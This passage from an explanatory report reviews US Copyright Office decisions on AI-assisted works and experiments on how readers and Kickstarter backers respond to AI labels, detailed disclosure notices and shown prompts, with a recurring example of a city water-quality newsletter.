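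Describing a great deal of prompting doesn't necessarily help an applicant register a copyright. Jason Allen told the US Copyright Office that he had used at least 624 prompts to make his prize-winning picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The office still refused to register it because Allen would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. In a January 2025 report, the office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

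Evidence of human editing can help a copyright claim, though. The same month, the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* after receiving a time-lapse video of Kent Keirsey making the image by choosing and combining AI-generated pieces. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces. In Petrie's file, the marked-up draft would likewise support a claim to the opening she rewrote, but her prompt would show that the chatbot had composed most of the rest.

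## How readers respond to labels and to detailed accounts

Even if the city prints Joan Petrie's prompt under the water-quality article, somebody still has to read the prompt, notice the word "reassuring" and ask about it. *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024) includes "Who cares?" among the 149 questions that 16 researchers, designers and engineers raised about the disclosure rule the EU was then planning.

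Most experiments on audience response have tested short AI labels. A few have tested longer notices, and one let viewers see the prompts used to make a picture.

### What a short label changes

Altay and Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, asked people to rate news headlines, some of which were labeled "AI-generated." According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated*, the label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Altay and Gilardi traced the effect to participants' assumption that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

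Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults from a panel that recruits people at randomly chosen addresses. All participants read an article about universal basic income, a policy of paying every citizen a regular sum, on a page that looked like the BBC News site. For half, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence."

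The label lowered readers' accuracy ratings of the article by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. Their support for the policy and their worry about misinformation online barely changed.

Half the participants first read a short passage about generative AI and its use in the news. Wang and colleagues expected the passage to make the label more damaging, but the label lowered the accuracy rating by roughly 0.08 points among people who had read it, compared with 0.24 among those who hadn't. In mid-2024, when the survey took place, about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Many more people have used it since, so the label's effect may be smaller now, although people who know AI better also know more about its mistakes.

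A label seems to have even less effect on what people believe about the subject. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Naming AI as the author made the arguments no less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that most participants believed the labels, yet the arguments still shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points. An AI label on Petrie's article might therefore slightly lower its accuracy rating but leave residents just as reassured about their water.

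### Whether labels help people judge what is true

A label can make readers more suspicious of headlines without helping them tell true ones from false ones. Suppose readers rate true headlines 3.4 out of 5 for accuracy and false ones 2.4. A label that lowers both ratings by 0.2 points leaves the one-point gap unchanged. Altay and Gilardi's results fit this pattern, since the label lowered ratings of both true and false headlines.

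Wang and colleagues used only one topic and did not test true articles against false ones, but they wrote two versions of the article. One gave both sides, and the other only praised the policy, under the headline "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK." If the label had made people read more critically, it should have lowered the perceived accuracy of the one-sided version more, but the drop was about the same for both. This matters for an article like Petrie's, where the most likely fault is a flattering choice of facts.

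In an experiment with more than 400 people, published in the Journal of Science Communication, an AI label on social media posts about science raised the credibility of misinformation and lowered trust in correct information, according to The Debrief.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues tested labels on pictures by showing participants true and false claims, some with AI-generated pictures and some with pictures made by people. According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the results were good for one kind of post and bad for two others.

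| Post | Does the picture have a label? | Effect of labeling on belief in the claim | Better judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-generated picture | Yes | Falls | Yes |
| True claim, AI-generated picture | Yes | Falls | No |
| False claim, human-made picture | No | Rises | No |

The last row shows the implied truth effect. People took the label as a judgment of the claim, although it described only the picture. The EU rule could cause the same confusion in Petrie's newsletter, where the picture would need a label but the reviewed article beside it would not. Residents who saw "AI" on the picture might doubt the nitrate figures, which are correct.

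Readers who see no label aren't neutral either. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), Akpinar, Avula and colleagues asked 69 people, nearly all of whom knew language models well, to rate abstracts of research papers. Some participants were told how each abstract had been written, and the others had to guess. Their guesses were confident but unreliable, and what they believed about AI's part affected how clear and credible they found an abstract. Participants gave the highest ratings to abstracts written by a person and then edited by a model.

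Readers can also lose trust in a publisher without finding fault with the article. In an experiment by Toff and Simon (2023), people trusted news less when it had an AI label but still rated the articles as accurate and fair. Trust fell less when the article listed the sources the AI had used. A link to the water department's PDF might therefore do more for Petrie's newsletter than a better-worded label, and it would let residents check the figures.

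### A longer notice on news articles

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers respond better to a fuller explanation of how content was made, as supporters of process disclosure might expect. Its 40 participants, recruited around a research campus, each read 12 short articles on politics and lifestyle over three sessions. ChatGPT had rewritten all the articles from real news stories, some lightly and some heavily.

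Participants saw no notice in the first session. In the other two, one group saw a one-line notice, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a notice of about 60 words above articles of 250 to 300 words. It listed the kinds of work AI had done, stated that a human had reviewed the article, mentioned the outlet's commitment to transparency and ended with an email address for reporting errors.

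After each article, participants could spend a token, which they believed was scarce, to see which news story the article came from. After each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the fictional outlet. Prajod and colleagues excluded six people who admitted missing or skipping a notice, and analyzed the other 34.

| Measure | No notice | One line | Detailed notice |
|---|---|---|---|
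| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Checked an article's source | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |

The one-line notice did little harm. The detailed notice was associated with fewer subscriptions, but it lowered trust scores only for lifestyle articles. Several participants thought a single line was enough for topics such as fashion, so 60 words about editorial procedure may have seemed excessive for those articles.

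The subscription figures come from very few people. The published averages imply that 18 people saw the detailed notices and answered the question twice, with 10 yeses out of 36. The 16 people who saw a one-line notice gave 14 yeses out of 32. If the extra detail made no difference and the answers were independent, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in six. The fall from 50% to 28% just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall was significant only for the articles that AI had mostly written, where 22% would subscribe.

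The session without notices always came first, and answering its questions about trust may have made participants more critical of whatever they read next. The 50% figure also combines both groups, so it doesn't show whether the people who later saw the detailed notices were less keen to subscribe from the start.

The rise in source checking is the best evidence that a notice leads readers to act. But more participants said they based their choices on interest in the topic (22) than on trust (19), and eight said they spent a token because they had reached the last article. Some of the increase may therefore have come from practice with the tokens.

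When asked which notice they preferred, 22 of the 34 participants chose the detailed one. Participants liked knowing which steps AI had done, and some saw the address for reporting errors as a step toward accountability. This preference is consistent with the lower subscription rate. One participant, who saw no reason to pay an outlet that makes most of its articles with AI, said "then I can just get the news myself." That reader acted on information from the notice, which counts as a success for disclosure even though the outlet lost a subscriber.

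Newsrooms have also tried disclosure notices on their own audiences. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports mixed results from work with ten newsrooms that already used AI regularly.

Showing exactly where AI contributed can also lower readers' opinion of the author. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan rate the author of a text, then told them what percentage of it AI had written or edited and highlighted the sentences. The percentages were invented, since AI had written all the texts. Ratings of the author generally fell, and they fell most for personal and social writing, such as a letter to a friend in the hospital. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. This suggests that Bellingham's resident might have minded a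 highlighted copy of the city's sympathetic reply much more than Petrie's readers would mind a highlighted article about nitrate.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Kickstarter, where people pay for products that creators have yet to make, offers evidence of how people spend when AI use is disclosed. Since August 29, 2023, it has required creators to explain how they use AI, and it publishes the answers in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. It can suspend projects that don't comply, and its staff can ask for evidence when an answer is unclear.

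Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They searched titles and descriptions for AI terms, from "machine learning" to "ChatGPT," and classed about 5,300 projects as AI-related. Then they compared the change in these projects' outcomes with the change in all the others'. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced every project equally, such as a bad year for crowdfunding.

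After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the comparison predicted. Their chance of reaching the funding goal fell by nearly six percentage points.

The rule may not have caused the whole fall. Only 1,220 projects disclosed AI use. If the keywords matched the same share of projects after the rule as in the whole sample, they matched about 3,100 projects, and fewer than four in ten of those had a disclosure. The rest may have broken the rule or mentioned AI for another reason, such as being a book about machine learning. The 39.8% fall is therefore for projects that mention AI, most of which, on this estimate, disclosed nothing.

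Such projects could have lost money for other reasons. Backers may have tired of AI gadgets, or become more hostile to AI art, during 2023 and 2024. Image generators also became better and easier to use, so more people could quickly put together a weak project. Wang and Liang show that AI-related projects and the others followed similar trends in the year before the rule. An earlier decline is therefore unlikely, but one could have begun at about the same time as the rule.

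They also matched each project that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule and with others that disclosed nothing. The estimated loss was larger in this comparison, at about 63% of funds and 47% of backers, which suggests the notices mattered. But they could not tell which of the earlier projects had used AI, because nobody had to disclose it then. Some of the loss may come from the AI work itself, since backers who dislike AI pictures can often recognize them without a notice.

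### Specific, modest notices lost less

Wang and Liang then had a language model score each disclosure for how clear and specific it was. Projects with more specific disclosures raised about 2.7 times as much as those with vaguer ones, or about twice as much after allowing for the disclosures' other qualities. The difference may arise because good creators write better, although it held when Wang and Liang also controlled for the style of the whole project description.

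Their online experiments deal with that problem more directly. They took disclosures from real Kickstarter projects and used ChatGPT to write a contrasting version of each, such as a vague version of a specific disclosure. Participants read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to back the project.

| What differed between the two versions | Less | More |
|---|---|---|
| Specific detail about the AI use | 3.2 | 4.8 |
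| Authentic, personal tone | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Enthusiasm about AI | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Amount of work done by AI | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Specific detail worked mainly by making the creator seem more competent. Enthusiasm backfired because it made people suspect "AI washing," or exaggerated claims about AI. The experiments were small, with about 40 people per version, and no participant spent real money. They show that creators who have to disclose should be specific and calm. But they did not compare disclosure with silence, so creators who can choose might still raise more money by saying nothing.

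The amount of work AI did affected readers' responses more than any choice of wording. A creator who used AI for nearly everything can say so clearly and truthfully and still look incompetent, so such creators have the strongest reason to understate AI's share.

### Why detail hurt one group and helped the other

More detail seemed to put off news readers and attract Kickstarter backers. The two studies mean different things by detail, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The detailed news notices were longer but still general. One mentioned AI support for "various stages of the editorial process" without naming the tool or describing what the reviewer had checked. It also praised the outlet's "responsible innovation," the sort of language that made backers suspicious. The better disclosures in Wang and Liang's Kickstarter study explained what the AI had done. A fair test would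 give news readers two notices of equal length, one stating principles and the other giving facts about the article.

Kickstarter backers and news readers also needed different things. A backer pays months in advance for an object that may never arrive, and so benefits from evidence that the creator understands the work. A news reader already has the article and can judge much of it directly. Backers can ignore a Kickstarter notice, whereas Prajod and colleagues told participants to read theirs and excluded those who hadn't. Their result therefore describes attentive readers, who are a small part of most newsletters' audiences.

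The reason for using AI can matter as much as the amount. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said it had used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had used them to save money. A voluntary notice lets the publisher choose which reason to mention. Petrie could truthfully write that AI made the report easier for residents to understand, and a reader would have no reason to think of reassurance.

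### Notices that nobody reads

*Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) argues that detailed notices could become dark patterns, designs that steer or mislead users for a company's benefit. Readers may scroll past a block of text about AI and assume from its presence that the outlet is being open with them. The publisher would then have met its obligations, and perhaps gained some trust, without informing them. Some participants in the news experiment compared the long notices to cookie banners, which people accept without reading.

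Prajod acknowledges that no study has tested this, and the news experiment can't settle it. Participants didn't trust the outlet more when its articles had detailed notices, so the notices weren't giving empty reassurance to people who read them. But the people most at risk are those who see that a notice exists and skip it. Six participants missed or skipped a notice, even though the notices were at the top of the page and everyone had been asked to read them, and Prajod and colleagues excluded those six. Measuring the trust of people like them would be a good way to look for a dark pattern.

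A notice can also go unread without being deceptive. It would be harsh to call Petrie's full record a dark pattern if 4,990 of 5,000 subscribers ignored it and the other ten found everything they wanted. The term fits better when a publisher hides an embarrassing fact in text it expects people to skip.

Prajod's team followed up the news experiment with an eye-tracking study. Prajod concludes from it that a very short notice that AI was used can leave readers wondering what the AI did, so they spend extra effort searching the article for signs of it. They learn little from this, since people are poor at recognizing AI text.

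Prajod favors a short line that stays visible, with an "i" button for readers who want more detail. Participants suggested this design, including eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice. They also suggested a bar showing AI's share of the work, a single page about the outlet's general use of AI, and a "no AI used" label. Kusters and colleagues have built and evaluated interactive versions, including a timeline of who did which task and a chatbot that answers questions about how an article was made.

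Showing details on request would suit prompts, which can be much longer than a casual reader wants to see. Weekly's proposal for web pages would let a browser offer a button for this. But Prajod's case for details on request rests on what people asked for in interviews, and people often ask for information that they never open. A button could also help publishers hide things. Petrie's city could print "AI helped with this article" in the newsletter and put the instruction "Keep the tone reassuring" two clicks away, where it would be public but almost nobody would see it.

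### Showing readers the prompt

LeeYouk's experiment came closest to testing whether viewers use a prompt. LeeYouk built a mock social media feed in which creators could attach their source pictures, chat logs and prompts to a post, mark the areas AI had changed and explain why. Fifteen viewers looked at nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and could click a label to open the record behind a picture. An automatic detector flagged AI pictures that had no disclosure.

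Viewers liked the records but did not believe the pictures. They rated one disclosed AI picture of a world leader 3.5 out of 5 for comfort with its disclosure and 1.7 for trust in its authenticity. Fourteen of the 15 said the information helped them decide how much to trust an image. One viewer learned from the record that AI had altered a photograph of graves and called the change "inauthentic and unnecessary." A plain AI label would not have given the viewer enough information to judge the creator's decision.

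Some of the records were wrong. In a parallel test, 15 creators filled in disclosures for pictures that LeeYouk had supplied. One picture came with no chat log, but three creators attached chat links to it, all from other tasks. Another creator chose "audio cleanup" as the AI technique for three still images. Viewers who trusted a record because it looked complete would have believed some of these mistakes.

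LeeYouk's study doesn't show that people would open such records on their own, because a checklist told the viewers to do so. It also doesn't isolate the effect of prompts, because they came with sources, marked areas and the detector's result. A search of recent preprints found no experiment that shows the prompt to some readers and withholds it from others. Any prediction about the effect of printing Petrie's prompt is therefore a guess. Printing it might work like the specific disclosures on Kickstarter and make her look competent, or it might persuade residents that the city was managing their feelings.

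In a simple test, researchers could send residents the same article with no notice, with one line about AI, with a statement of what Petrie checked, or with that statement and the prompt. Trust ratings would be the easiest to collect but would be weak evidence of whether anybody uses the account. It would be better to count how many people opened the PDF, noticed that nitrate had risen, or wrote to the city to ask about the tone. Letters would be rare, so the test would have to be large. If 5% of residents wrote in without the prompt and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be more than 12 times the size of the whole sample that Prajod and colleagues analyzed.
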